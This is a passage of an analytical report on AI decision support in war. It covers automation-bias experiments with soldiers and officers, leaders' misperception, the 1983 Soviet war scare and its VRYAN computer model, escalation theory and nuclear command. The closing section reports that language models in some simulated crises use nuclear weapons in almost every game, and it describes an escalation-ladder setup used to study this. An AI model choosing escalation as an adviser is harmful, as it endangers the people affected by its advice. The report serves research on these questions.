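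Practice scores again allow a rough correction. They suggest that cadets would already have been right in about 199 of the roughly 258 rounds in which they received correct advice. Subtracting those 199 from the 229 rounds counted as aversion leaves about 30, or 6 per cent of all cadet rounds. The same calculation for civilians leaves about 304 rounds, or 19 per cent. The time limit probably made first answers worse than in practice. If cadets got only 65 per cent of their first answers right, their corrected figure would be about 12 per cent.

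On these estimates, participants ignored good corrections perhaps two or three times as often as they accepted bad ones, not five or eleven times as the published figures imply. The two groups may also differ in how averse they are. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. The finding about automation bias does not have this problem, since changing a right answer to a wrong one is a mistake whatever the reason for it.

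Why the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and exposure to AI, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task, but adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference. They were volunteers from one course, 72 per cent of them men, and took the test three years after the civilians, with ChatGPT released in between. All were American, whereas the civilians came from nine countries.

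Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in training. The description made almost no difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the descriptions were true. In the experiment, however, the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. If officers respond to claims about testing, somebody needs to check that suppliers' claims are true.

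### Approving strikes on a machine's word

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Shereshevsky wrote with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closer to targeting than the aircraft test, which involves no decision to kill. The researchers built a replica of a real decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants were to assess intelligence from either AI or human analysts about a target. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the machine because it seemed objective, or prefer a human source because they worried about accountability.

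Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information about the recommendation eliminated the difference. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), "explainable AI" features led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

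This is the most relevant experiment so far, because the participants were military personnel, the interface copied a real one, and the decision was about a strike. It is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a computer more than a colleague. But neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of the effect, so it is unclear whether it is large enough to meaningfully change the number of strikes in a campaign.

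The comparison also does not show whether people trusted the machine too much. In a hypothetical case, reviewers might approve a mistaken target 80 per cent of the time when an officer recommends it and 70 per cent when software does. They would look averse to the algorithm, but they would still approve seven out of ten of the software's mistakes. To detect automation bias, researchers need to know which recommendations are wrong and count how many of them people approve.

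Whether the preference for the officer was a mistake depends on how reliable the two sources were. A reviewer who has no accuracy figures for a new program may reasonably prefer an officer who can answer questions and take the blame. In that case, the extra information gave people a reason to trust the program that they had lacked before, rather than correcting a bias.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes an Australian project's 2024 experiments on decisions to shoot. Participants went through simulated battlefield scenes with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. The labels had no significant effect on whether people fired. The researchers limit this finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident in what they see for themselves. According to a related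 article from the Australian Army Research Centre, most researchers assume people will give a tool's data at least some weight, but this may not always be true.

This fits the aircraft survey, where people changed their answers more often when the picture was harder to read. If people rely on the machine mainly when their own evidence is poor, a soldier looking at a street may ignore the machine's labels, while an officer at headquarters who knows the target only through the software has little other evidence to use. The Australian result would then be weak evidence about how people review target lists.

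### What senior officers say they trust

All these experiments concern tactical tasks. Lushenko set out to study strategic decisions in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) by surveying officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, many of whose students become generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new military technology and rated how much they would trust it. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, such as precision, human control, expected civilian deaths and legal oversight. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature affects trust when several change at once.

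Civilian deaths affected the officers' trust most. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust was 0.31 lower when the technology caused the most civilian deaths than when it caused the fewest. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise, though one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Trust averaged 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09. Competition, in the form of China or Russia also having the technology, made no clear difference.

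The survey had officers imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts "a new AI-enabled military technology" for missions such as strikes, intelligence collection or protection. They thought carefully about the technology, but they were not judging strategic advice, such as a recommendation about deterring a rival or ending a war. Lushenko argues that senior officers apply similar standards at every level of war, but suggests that researchers who doubt this could add explicitly strategic scenarios. That would be worthwhile, because strategic recommendations usually come without a precision score or an estimate of deaths.

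The sample was also small. In a 2024 Brookings commentary on the same survey, Lushenko reports nearly 100 usable responses, collected in October 2023, and describes them as a convenience sample that does not represent the US military. The survey recorded officers' stated views rather than their behavior, and someone who sincerely reports distrusting AI can still accept its suggestions at the end of a long shift.

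The Brookings commentary also covers a later survey of nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. They were more willing than the senior officers to work with less accurate AI, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. The West Point cadets seem more sceptical, since more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the comparable civilians mostly agreed. The two surveys asked different questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but the difference is a reason not to treat the West Point result as typical of young officers.

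### What short experiments leave out

These studies suggest that automatic deference is less common than many critics assume. Cadets usually kept their correct answers when an algorithm contradicted them, Israeli personnel preferred a human source, and senior officers said their trust depended on conditions. This is fairly good evidence about how attentive people treat an unfamiliar machine for a few minutes, but a targeting cell in wartime works differently in several ways.

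In the aircraft tests, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and the program reminded them what they had answered. A reviewer with a target list usually sees the software's answer first and may never form their own. Changing an answer takes more effort than agreeing with one, so these tests may understate how often people would accept wrong advice at work.

Experience with the machine may matter even more. The participants had only a few encounters with an adviser that was wrong half the time, whereas soldiers may use a system for months, find it almost always right, and learn that checking it is a waste of time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

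Better software can be worth having even if it makes its users careless. Suppose a program produces 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and alert reviewers catch 80 of those, so 20 get through. If a better program makes only ten mistakes, no more than ten can get through, even if the reviewers catch none. This comparison favours the better program as long as its remaining mistakes are no worse than the old ones. The comparison could be dangerously wrong if an enemy has learned what fools the software, or if most of the remaining errors involve schools and clinics with outdated labels.

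None of the experiments reproduced the fatigue, workload or pressure from superiors that reviewers may face, so they can't settle whether press reports of twenty-second reviews in Gaza describe deference to a machine or obedience to a commander. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction, arguing that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them. A reviewer who judges the algorithm's accuracy correctly may still be unable to fix the problem. They suggest testing this with whole teams in a laboratory.

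The evidence also leaves out errors of omission, in which people overlook something when a machine does not flag it. In the aircraft test, people who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer, so Kahn and colleagues could not measure these errors. For a commander who sees only what a detector has flagged, they may be the more common kind, and they are harder to notice because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. No experiment asked national leaders, or people playing them, to make a strategic choice.

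### Training

Governments mostly recommend training. The US-led Political Declaration on military AI urges states to train users well enough to understand a system's limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. West Point teaches all cadets the basics of working with AI, and its cadets made fewer errors of commission than the civilians. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that the teaching caused the difference.

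The larger survey suggests that the amount of training matters. If people with a little background in AI are the most likely to switch answers on its advice, a one-hour introduction could make a complete beginner rely on it more. People with more background did seem to use the advice better. Among participants who had done badly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn examined the switches that changed whether an answer was right. About half of these switches were improvements for those with the least background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. But the survey compared people who already differed in background, so it does not establish what a course would do.

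An academy could test this directly by randomly assigning half of a class to take its AI course before the aircraft test and the other half afterwards. A few hundred cadets would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between the cadets and the civilians. The content of the course matters as well as its length, since the Patriot crew had plenty of training, but too little of it covered false alarms.

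### Explanations

*Black Box Warfare* provides the best military evidence that explanations change what people do, because fuller information closed the gap between the machine and the officer. A 2023 monograph from the US National Intelligence University found in a controlled study that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI agent's recommendations were easier to explain. But experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms, so a tool can improve people's work even when they are reluctant to use it.

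Explanations can also persuade people to accept a mistake. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, warn that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. An interface that leads people to approve more machine-recommended strikes has reduced aversion if the strikes are sound, but has created automation bias if they are not. Its designers should therefore test whether its explanations lead people to approve more of the right recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones.

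The content of the explanation probably matters more than how well it reads. If it says only that a building "matches the pattern of a command post", a reviewer has nothing to check. If it also gives the date of the latest satellite image, a reviewer who sees that the image is seven years old can ask for a new one.

Varying the appearance of alerts to stop users from clicking through them out of habit is a less certain remedy. In the National Intelligence University's study, people who did not consider themselves experts were significantly more likely to accept an AI agent's recommendations when the agent presented them differently each time. Those recommendations concerned display settings, so the finding may not apply to recommendations about targets, but it is a reason to test such designs before relying on them.

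### Independent checks

Romeo and Conti's review found that the most effective designs make people critically examine the software's output and verify it independently. The sequence of the aircraft test suggests one such procedure, in which reviewers record their own assessment before seeing the software's recommendation. They then have an answer to defend, and the record shows how often the software changes their minds.

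This takes time, so a headquarters with 1,000 recommendations a day could do it only for a sample, such as 50 chosen at random. It could also extend the practice of planting known errors in a target list. Suppose staff plant 40 wrong targets, showing reviewers the software's recommendation for half of them and only the underlying evidence for the rest. If reviewers approve 12 of the 20 with a recommendation and 5 of the 20 without one, the recommendation probably accounts for about seven of the 12 mistakes. The other five point to poor evidence or hurried work, which better training in AI would not fix.

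A second reviewer, like a second sensor, helps only if the check is independent. The reviewer needs a source of information that the software did not use, and the authority to delay the strike until that information arrives. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide has no time for this, so the checking has to happen in exercises, where trainers can feed the system false missile tracks and see whether anyone holds fire.

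## Misperception, escalation and the decision to go to war

No experiment has tested how national leaders use software when deciding whether to start a war. But political scientists studied how leaders misread other states long before such software existed, and their theories help us work out what AI analysis would change.

### How leaders misread other states

Leaders tend to fit new information into their existing beliefs, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident in those beliefs. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) supports this partly with an experiment on playing cards. People took longer to recognise a black diamond or a red spade than an ordinary card, and sometimes mistook it for an ordinary one.

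Jervis did not think this was necessarily irrational. A foreign minister who revised every belief with each new telegram could not make policy. Evidence about intentions usually supports several readings, and people who turn out to be right often reason the same way as those who turn out to be wrong. Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi move into his own view of Hitler as readily as Neville Chamberlain did. Even so, Jervis thought leaders more often keep a belief too long than drop it too soon.

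These errors tend to follow patterns. Leaders see other states as more hostile and more centralised than those states really are. When another state does something unwelcome, they blame its motives and forget that it may be reacting to them. They also assume that their own messages are clear. In November 1941 Washington told the army commander at Pearl Harbor to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside, but he took it to mean sabotage.

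Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that the worst intelligence failures come mainly from leaders' psychology, not from analysts missing data, and that leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. One of his cases is the surprise attack on Israel in October 1973. Israeli commanders had thought an attack more likely that May, when none came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility over the false alarm, and in October he could not persuade his colleagues although he was right.

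Betts also doubted the usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis, devil's advocates and merging agencies, because each creates new problems. A devil's advocate can make a cabinet hear a neglected view, but one who opposes every plan soon becomes easy to ignore. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, returns to the paradox in this work that major failures keep happening even though accurate signals are always somewhere in the system beforehand.

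### What a machine analyst would change

Software would help most with the volume of material. Betts recalled that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he never had time to read all the intelligence relevant to his work. Software could also help people notice when the evidence contradicts their beliefs. According to Jervis, people easily explain away contradictory information that arrives bit by bit, because each piece looks too small to matter, but they are more likely to change their minds if it arrives all at once. A program could collect, say, forty small discrepancies over a year and show them to a minister on one page.

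More computing power would not resolve real ambiguity. Jervis compares it to looking with one eye at a ball that could be a golf ball close by or a basketball further away. If a neighbour would call up its reserves either to attack or out of fear of being attacked, the call-up alone doesn't show why it did so. Software also wouldn't stop leaders from dismissing correct estimates. A prime minister who ignores good analysts can also ignore a good program, and a program that raised a false alarm in May 1973 would have had less credibility in October, as Elazar did.

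AI could make some misperceptions worse. If a warning system collects data on the enemy but not on its own side's exercises and patrols, the enemy's reactions to those activities will look unprovoked. Designers could add the missing data if the armed services agreed to release it. A program that searches for patterns may also strengthen people's tendency to see a single plan behind unrelated events.

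Leaders may not believe what a decision-support program finds. Yarhi-Milo proposes that leaders judge an adversary's intentions more from vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings, while intelligence services rely more on military forces they can count. Software that an intelligence service builds will probably also give more weight to those forces.

In Jervis's view, perception and judgement are almost inseparable when people interpret another state's behaviour, which is a deeper problem for anyone who hopes to leave prediction to machines and judgement to people. Someone who calls a neighbour's mobilisation "defensive" is relying on a theory of what the neighbour wants. That theory may already be in the labels a model learned from, and a minister who receives only the forecast cannot see it.

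### The escalation argument, step by step

Several writers fear that software could help to start a war that neither side wanted. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, makes the case for nuclear crises, and Luba Zatsepina makes a related one in a brief that Erskine collected. The general argument has five steps:

- Evidence about a rival's intentions is sparse, and the rival can fake it.
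- Models learn from past cases that may not resemble the present one.
- Their output reaches leaders as a number, which looks more certain than it is.
- Leaders have little time to question it.
- The rival cannot tell whether the resulting move was deliberate, and answers it as if it were.

A small calculation shows how the problems with evidence and past cases combine. Suppose 5 per cent of past crises ended in an attack. Troops massed on the border before 90 per cent of the attacks, but also in 30 per cent of the crises that ended peacefully. A model that learned from this record would put the risk of attack at about 14 per cent when troops mass and at less than 1 per cent when they don't.

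If attackers learn to hide their troops and bluffers learn to display them, satellites might show troops massing before half of all attacks and in half of all bluffs. Troop movements would no longer help predict an attack, and the risk would be 5 per cent whether or not troops were seen massing. The old model would still report 14 per cent when they were and less than 1 per cent when they weren't. Deception can therefore make a model underestimate the risk as well as overestimate it, whereas the escalation argument is mostly about false alarms.

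Human analysts who relied on the same record would make the same mistake. People also reason from the wrong past cases, often before they have analysed the new one. Jervis notes that when President Truman heard that North Korea had invaded the South, he first thought of Japan's invasion of Manchuria. But the shortage of cases is a bigger problem for a statistical model. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, point out that a war involves many decisions to use force but only one decision to start it, usually against a new enemy.

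Confident words can mislead as badly as numbers, so the worry about numbers is only partly right. In 1984 US intelligence agencies, trying to explain unusual Soviet military preparations, twice told the president they believed strongly that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review since partly declassified, found that the evidence had not justified such certainty.

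The Board recommended using more numbers, giving each plausible interpretation a rough probability and an estimate of the danger of wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 analysts could reasonably have thought Soviet fear less likely than propaganda, but ignoring real fear would have been far more dangerous than mistaking propaganda for fear. The president could not have seen that difference in danger from a single figure of "20 per cent".

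Leaders have very little time to decide when missiles may be on their way, but most decisions to go to war are slower. The American and British governments spent months preparing for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. If a cabinet were told that a neighbour was 70 per cent likely to attack within a month, it would have days to question the warning, unless its members feared that the neighbour would strike first.

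Rivals misread each other's unintended moves long before AI. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both tried to limit which targets they bombed. Jervis reports that this restraint broke down partly because neither side could bomb as accurately as it thought, and because each assumed that the other understood its limits. Software adds new ways for such misreadings to happen. In a scenario by Ashley Deeks, an autonomous underwater vehicle fails to recognize a warning shot, which contributes to a war.

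It is unclear how a rival would react to learning that a machine was responsible. Deeks suggests that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. Johnson sees a possible advantage, because leaders may lose less face by backing down from a danger they did not fully control. He adds that his argument, like much of the theory of nuclear crises, is mostly deductive, because there is little evidence on nuclear escalation.

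Even if all five steps are right, war does not have to follow. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson studied arms races as exchanges in which each side responds to the other. In a simplified version, one state raises its alert level by 10 points for an exercise. Its rival answers with a fraction r of that increase, the first state answers with the same fraction of the rival's increase, and so on. The first state's total increase is:

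10(1 + r² + r⁴ + …) = 10 / (1 − r²)

If r is 0.5, the total is about 13 points and the scare fades. If r is 0.9, the total is about 53, and if r is 1 or more, it has no limit. Software makes a scare larger if it leads each side to respond more strongly to the other's precautions. Speeding up the exchange does not change the total, but it leaves people less time to intervene. Ten rounds take ten days at one round a day, but only ten hours at one an hour. Either side can end the exchange by not responding.

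### VRYAN, a computer model of a surprise attack

The Soviet preparations that puzzled US analysts in 1984 included an early attempt to forecast war by computer. Fischer (1997) recounts in *A Cold War Conundrum* that Soviet intelligence went on alert in 1981 to watch for a surprise US nuclear attack. The programme that collected the warning signs was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN when the word for "surprise" was included. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer document in *Forecasting Nuclear War* how the KGB and East Germany's Stasi worked on it together from 1981 to 1989.

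The KGB also had a special unit to run a computer model, which the Board says was meant to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of strength between the two sides. The model would warn leaders if the Soviet Union became so weak that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. Its database held more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to an excerpt from the review in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program that helped*. On a scale that set US strength at 100, the model's experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 or more and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score had fallen to about 45.

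This score measured relative strength and contained no direct evidence of what American leaders intended. It rested on the assumption, shaped by the memory of Germany's surprise invasion in 1941, that a much stronger United States would be tempted to attack. Better data on missiles and steel output could not test that assumption. If a bad year for the Soviet economy had pushed the score below 40, the computer would have reported greater danger even if nothing had changed in Washington.

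The collection of warning signs had a similar weakness. In *KGB: The Inside Story* (1990), Christopher Andrew and Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, describe a vicious circle. Moscow asked its officers abroad for signs of war preparations, they reported alarming details they did not believe, and Moscow took the reports as confirmation. The circle did not depend on a computer, but a model that counted each report as evidence would have made it harder to notice.

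Several events in 1983 could have reinforced such fears. That September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The KGB's foreign intelligence chief told the head of the Stasi that the Soviet side had been certain it was a spy plane. In November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* recounts that an American general, Leonard Perroots, saw signs of the alert and chose not to respond. The Board thought that officers had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet thinking might have changed.

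Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war and whether the computer mattered. The Board concluded that key Soviet leaders genuinely feared a US first strike and that the United States might have put relations on "a hair trigger". History News Network's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified* presents the Board's review as proof that the scare was real. Other documents released by the National Security Archive, a research group, suggest that some Soviet leaders exaggerated their fear to stop the deployment of new US missiles in Europe.

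In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) uses archives from across the former Warsaw Pact to argue that there was no near miss in November 1983. On this account, RYAN was then little more than a fledgling research project and stayed far from operational for years. Yuri Andropov, who led the KGB and then the Soviet Union, told the Stasi's chief in 1981 that the Americans were arming for war but did not want to start one, and hoped to prevail through military superiority alone. In June 1983 he warned a visiting American that war could start through miscalculation, which is different from expecting a planned attack.

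Miles has the better evidence about the computer. The Board called Soviet leaders highly dependent on the model, but a system that did not yet work properly could hardly have driven the alert of November 1983. The leaders' fear also seems to have come before the programme, since they were worried in the late 1970s and wanted it for that reason. That fear may have been real even if the computer had little to do with it. VRYAN is therefore a good example of how leaders' assumptions can get into a warning model, but it is weak evidence that such a model can push a state towards war.

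### Four complications when states decide on war

The fullest recent work on these questions comes from the research project that produced Erskine's report to the UN. In *Computer says, “war”?*, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect AI to contribute directly to decisions on war soon and call this inevitable, but admit that it is still speculation. AI already contributes indirectly through intelligence analysis, and companies have reportedly tested systems that predict enemy attacks, including one that predicts attacks by the Taliban. The project groups the likely problems into four "complications".

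The displacement of human judgement is the risk most closely related to the escalation argument. Deterrence assumes that the people on the other side can be afraid, hesitate and recognise a signal. If a government holds its fire to show restraint, its rival may not recognise the restraint if the rival's software records only that the government's forces are still in place. With decision support, people still make the decision, so this would happen only if they also accepted the software's assessment without asking what the pause meant.

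Automation bias is the second complication. Erskine and Miller treat it as an established human tendency, which is a stronger claim than the experiments on soldiers and officers support. Both also worry that people will lose skills. In work they summarise, Neil Renic argues that leaders who rely on decision-support AI will have less chance to develop the moral and political wisdom that decisions on war require. Karina Vold is more hopeful, and thinks the software could narrow tired commanders' options and help them picture what might happen.

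The opacity of machine learning raises a problem of legitimacy. A democratic government that goes to war has to explain why, and others may examine its reasons later, as a British inquiry did after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If a cabinet mobilised because of a 70 per cent forecast, ministers could show parliament the figure but might not be able to explain how it was produced. Sarah Logan, another contributor, notes that inquiries have relied on documents such as records of meetings. She proposes borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law, so that inquiries can assign responsibility even where records are missing and certainty is impossible.

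Software could also leave better records than people do. If a ministry kept the exact model and its inputs, an inquiry could rerun the forecast without one disputed report and see how much the result changed, which it can't do with a minister's memory. But the ministry would have to save every version, which is harder when suppliers replace their models every few months, and the inquiry would need access to secret data. Parliament would still need to know why the cabinet thought a 70 per cent risk justified mobilising.

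Finally, AI changes organisations, including their chains of command. A minister who can question a platform directly no longer has to wait for the analysts, and may miss their caveats. Betts notes that a preference for the latest raw data over finished analysis contributed to the US failure to foresee the Cyprus crisis of 1974. Always trusting the analysts is also unsafe. In the 1973 war, officials disregarded raw warning signs that contradicted the finished analysis.

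Leaders may also receive conflicting advice from different AI systems. Erskine and Miller point out that the US intelligence community has 18 organisations, many of them rivals, and each could build its own system. A president might then receive an estimate of 20 per cent from one agency and 60 per cent from another. The disagreement would be uncomfortable, but it would be useful if the two had used different evidence, because it would reveal the uncertainty. An official who merged the figures into 40 per cent would hide that uncertainty, and a president who had already decided could pick the figure that supported the decision.

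### Whether such systems weaken restraint

Toni Erskine and Jenny Davis make the project's boldest claim, that AI could make states less restrained about going to war. They describe many small systems spreading through a government, which they call "Borgs in the org" after the part-machine beings in *Star Trek*. They argue that as these systems become part of how a state deliberates, the state's structure and culture change, and it becomes worse at learning from experience. It then responds less to criticism from other states and is less likely to absorb international rules against using force.

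The mechanism Erskine and Davis propose is plausible. Officials who have argued about a condemned intervention may remember the argument the next time, whereas a model trained on the records may retain only whether the operation succeeded. But losing such learning matters only if it restrains states, and the invasion of Iraq went ahead in 2003 despite wide international opposition and without AI advice. Erskine and Davis have not measured the effect they theorise. Researchers could test it by comparing ministries that adopt these systems early with similar ones that adopt them late, to see which change their procedures more after public criticism.

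Other members of the project want to change institutions before harm occurs. Yee-Kuang Heng recommends training leaders and restructuring the bodies in which they make decisions, to reduce groupthink and the loss of skills. Mitja Sienknecht proposes an oversight body with designated people who would take responsibility for decisions that nobody can trace to a single person. An inquiry could then question these people, but ministers could also shift blame onto them unless the body had the authority to stop the cabinet from using a system.

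### Complexity and the people who connect the systems

In *Technology and Tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2025) worry less about any single program than about the complexity AI adds to an already complex process. They distinguish three kinds of complexity. Interactive and nonlinear complexity means parts affect one another in unexpected ways, so a small change can have large effects. Software complexity means people lose basic knowledge of how their systems work. Dynamic complexity comes from systems that operate in many places and on different timescales.

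Suppose a supplier updates a program that recognises vehicles, and the new version finds more trucks than the old one did, even in old images. A second program may classify the higher count as a build-up, and a third may then raise its estimate of the risk of war. Each program works as its team intended, but no new trucks have arrived. A staff that ran both versions side by side for a month would probably notice the discrepancy. If each program belonged to a different company, it might be nobody's job to compare them.

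That job would naturally fall to the people Müller and colleagues call integrators. They connect the developers, who may know little about war, with the political and military users, who may know little about software. Müller and colleagues give an example of poor integration from 1942, when US codebreakers worked out that Japan was about to attack Midway, partly because the Japanese kept reusing the same codeword for the island. Müller and colleagues argue that the Japanese users needed better training in using their codes.

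Müller and colleagues argue that advice to go to war is unfalsifiable, because nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. This is true of the decision as a whole, but some of the forecasts behind it can be tested. Staff can score hundreds of small forecasts about troop movements or ammunition. They can also check a warning that the neighbour will attack within a month, but only if the cabinet waits. If it strikes first, nobody can find out whether the warning was right.

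Integrators also have too few users, such as defence ministers, to compare two designs in a large trial. A minister who dislikes a warning about the system's limits can overrule the integrator or dismiss an outside contractor. Müller and colleagues want integrators to have senior standing, specific training and regular discussions with the people who use the system. Senior standing probably matters most, because an integrator who finds a fault in a war warning may have to tell a prime minister not to use it.

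### How better warning could prevent wars

The opposing case is that leaders already misread each other badly, and software could help them do better. In a brief for Erskine, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could strengthen "security dilemma sensibility". This means being open to the possibility that an adversary is acting out of fear, and that one's own actions may have caused that fear. They expect software to find patterns in past and current data that analysts overlook, but warn that relying on it too much could displace the personal contact that builds trust.

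The record of the Able Archer period suggests both the promise and the limit of using software to assemble warning signs. By 1984 US agencies knew that Moscow had asked its spies to look for signs of war preparations and had shortened the readiness times of its missile submarines. That June, the national intelligence officer for warning drew many such facts together in a memo, which the CIA's director sent to President Reagan. In August the agencies repeated their earlier conclusion in almost the same words. Software might have assembled the facts sooner, but the agencies explained them away even after the memo had assembled them.

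Software could be more useful as a source of rival explanations. Jervis recommended that governments assign people to argue for unpopular views, because such people notice things that others don't. In his example, from the Cuban missile crisis, several Soviet ships with unusually large hatches were riding high in the water on their way to Cuba, a sign of bulky but light cargo such as missiles. Only someone trying to prove that Moscow would take great risks was likely to see what this meant. A program could test every shipping record against ten such theories each night. It could also test reassuring theories, for instance that a mobilisation is a bluff or a precaution.

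Jervis thought that devil's advocates would work better if they believed what they were arguing, and a program cannot believe an argument in the way a person can. A leader could also easily switch the program off. But Jervis also suggested that people state in advance what evidence would count against their beliefs, and a program could help with this without believing anything. For example, a cabinet could record on Monday that it expects a neighbour planning an attack to move fuel forward, and the software could report on Friday that no fuel had moved.

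Better forecasts could also discourage wars that leaders start because they expect to win. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that states may fail to reach a deal because each has private information about its own strength and reasons to misrepresent it. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 units. The winner of a war would take all of it, and fighting would cost each side 15 units. If each expects a 70 per cent chance of victory, each demands at least 55 units, so no division satisfies both. If both believe the odds are even, each would accept as little as 35, so a deal is possible.

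If each government's software learns mainly from its own exercises and its own generals' reports, the two sides' forecasts may not converge, and both governments may become more confident of winning. Even a correct forecast can encourage war. Erica Harper of the Geneva Academy, a research centre on humanitarian law and human rights, suggested in 2024 that AI advice might deter unwinnable wars or those fought for revenge, and gave Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 as a possible example. But she also warned that expansionist governments could use it to find wars they could win. Which effect is larger would depend on what the government wants.

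### Nuclear warning and command

On 26 September 1983, less than two months before Able Archer, the Soviet early-warning system reported American missile launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. Jervis says people usually reject evidence that conflicts with what they already believe. Petrov did so, and in this case he was right. A rule that everyone must trust the more accurate sensor would have removed the check his judgement provided.

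Few people now propose to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. The theoretical case for it rests on deterrence, since an enemy has little to gain from testing a country's resolve if retaliation is automatic. Johnson counters that false alarms, hacking and data poisoning are dangers nobody could correct once the device was active. Johnson also describes the Soviet-era Perimetr, known in the West as the Dead Hand, as an automated system for launching retaliation, and mentions media reports that it now uses AI.

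Governments have made several commitments to keep people in control:

- In 2022 the United States pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.
- In the same year, France, Britain and the United States submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that included a promise of human control.
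- In September 2024, 61 states supported the REAIM blueprint, which calls for human control and involvement in such decisions.
- In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Erskine and Miller see an international consensus on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. None of these commitments is a treaty, however, and they leave open how much of the analysis software may do. In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. A president with a few minutes, one recommendation and no way to check it would satisfy a promise of human control but add little judgement.

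AI could also raise the risk even when it isn't used for advice, by making nuclear forces easier to find. Submarines and mobile missile launchers deter an attack because an enemy cannot expect to destroy them all. Erskine and Miller think AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike possible in the foreseeable future. But better ocean sensors and faster analysis of satellite images could make leaders less sure that their weapons would survive, and so more tempted to use them early in a crisis.

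In his brief for Erskine, Benjamin Zala adds that the same kind of pattern recognition can make a state more confident that its forces would survive. A government that trusts its submarines to survive a first strike can wait for a second radar to confirm a warning from the first. Zala says pattern recognition can also help to verify arms control agreements, and he recommends regular talks between governments about the dangers they see.

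## How language models behave as strategic advisers

Researchers study language models as strategic advisers by having them take part in simulated crises, because outsiders cannot watch a model advise a cabinet in a real one. The models use nuclear weapons in almost every game in some studies and hardly ever in others. Much of that difference comes from the rules the researchers wrote.

### How a simulated crisis works

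A simulation starts by giving each model a role. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) created two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. State Alpha has 1,944 warheads and a cautious young president. State Beta has 347 warheads, a far larger army and a leader profiled as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. A scenario then sets out the dispute and what each side stands to lose.

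On each turn the model picks an action. Payne's menu has 30 options, adapted from the "escalation ladder" that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Each option has a value that the models cannot see. These are some of them:

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Surrender completely |
| −15 | Stop military activity and propose a ceasefire |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
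| 40 | Hold large exercises and deploy forces |
| 80 | Launch a full-scale conventional assault |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Hit a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike and give a last warning |
| 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres |

Both sides choose at the same time, and the program works out the result and reports it in the next prompt. The program also supplies each model's memory. Payne's models received a list of the opponent's last five moves, plus a reminder of any earlier nuclear move that went far beyond what the opponent had announced. The reminder faded by about 15 per cent a turn.

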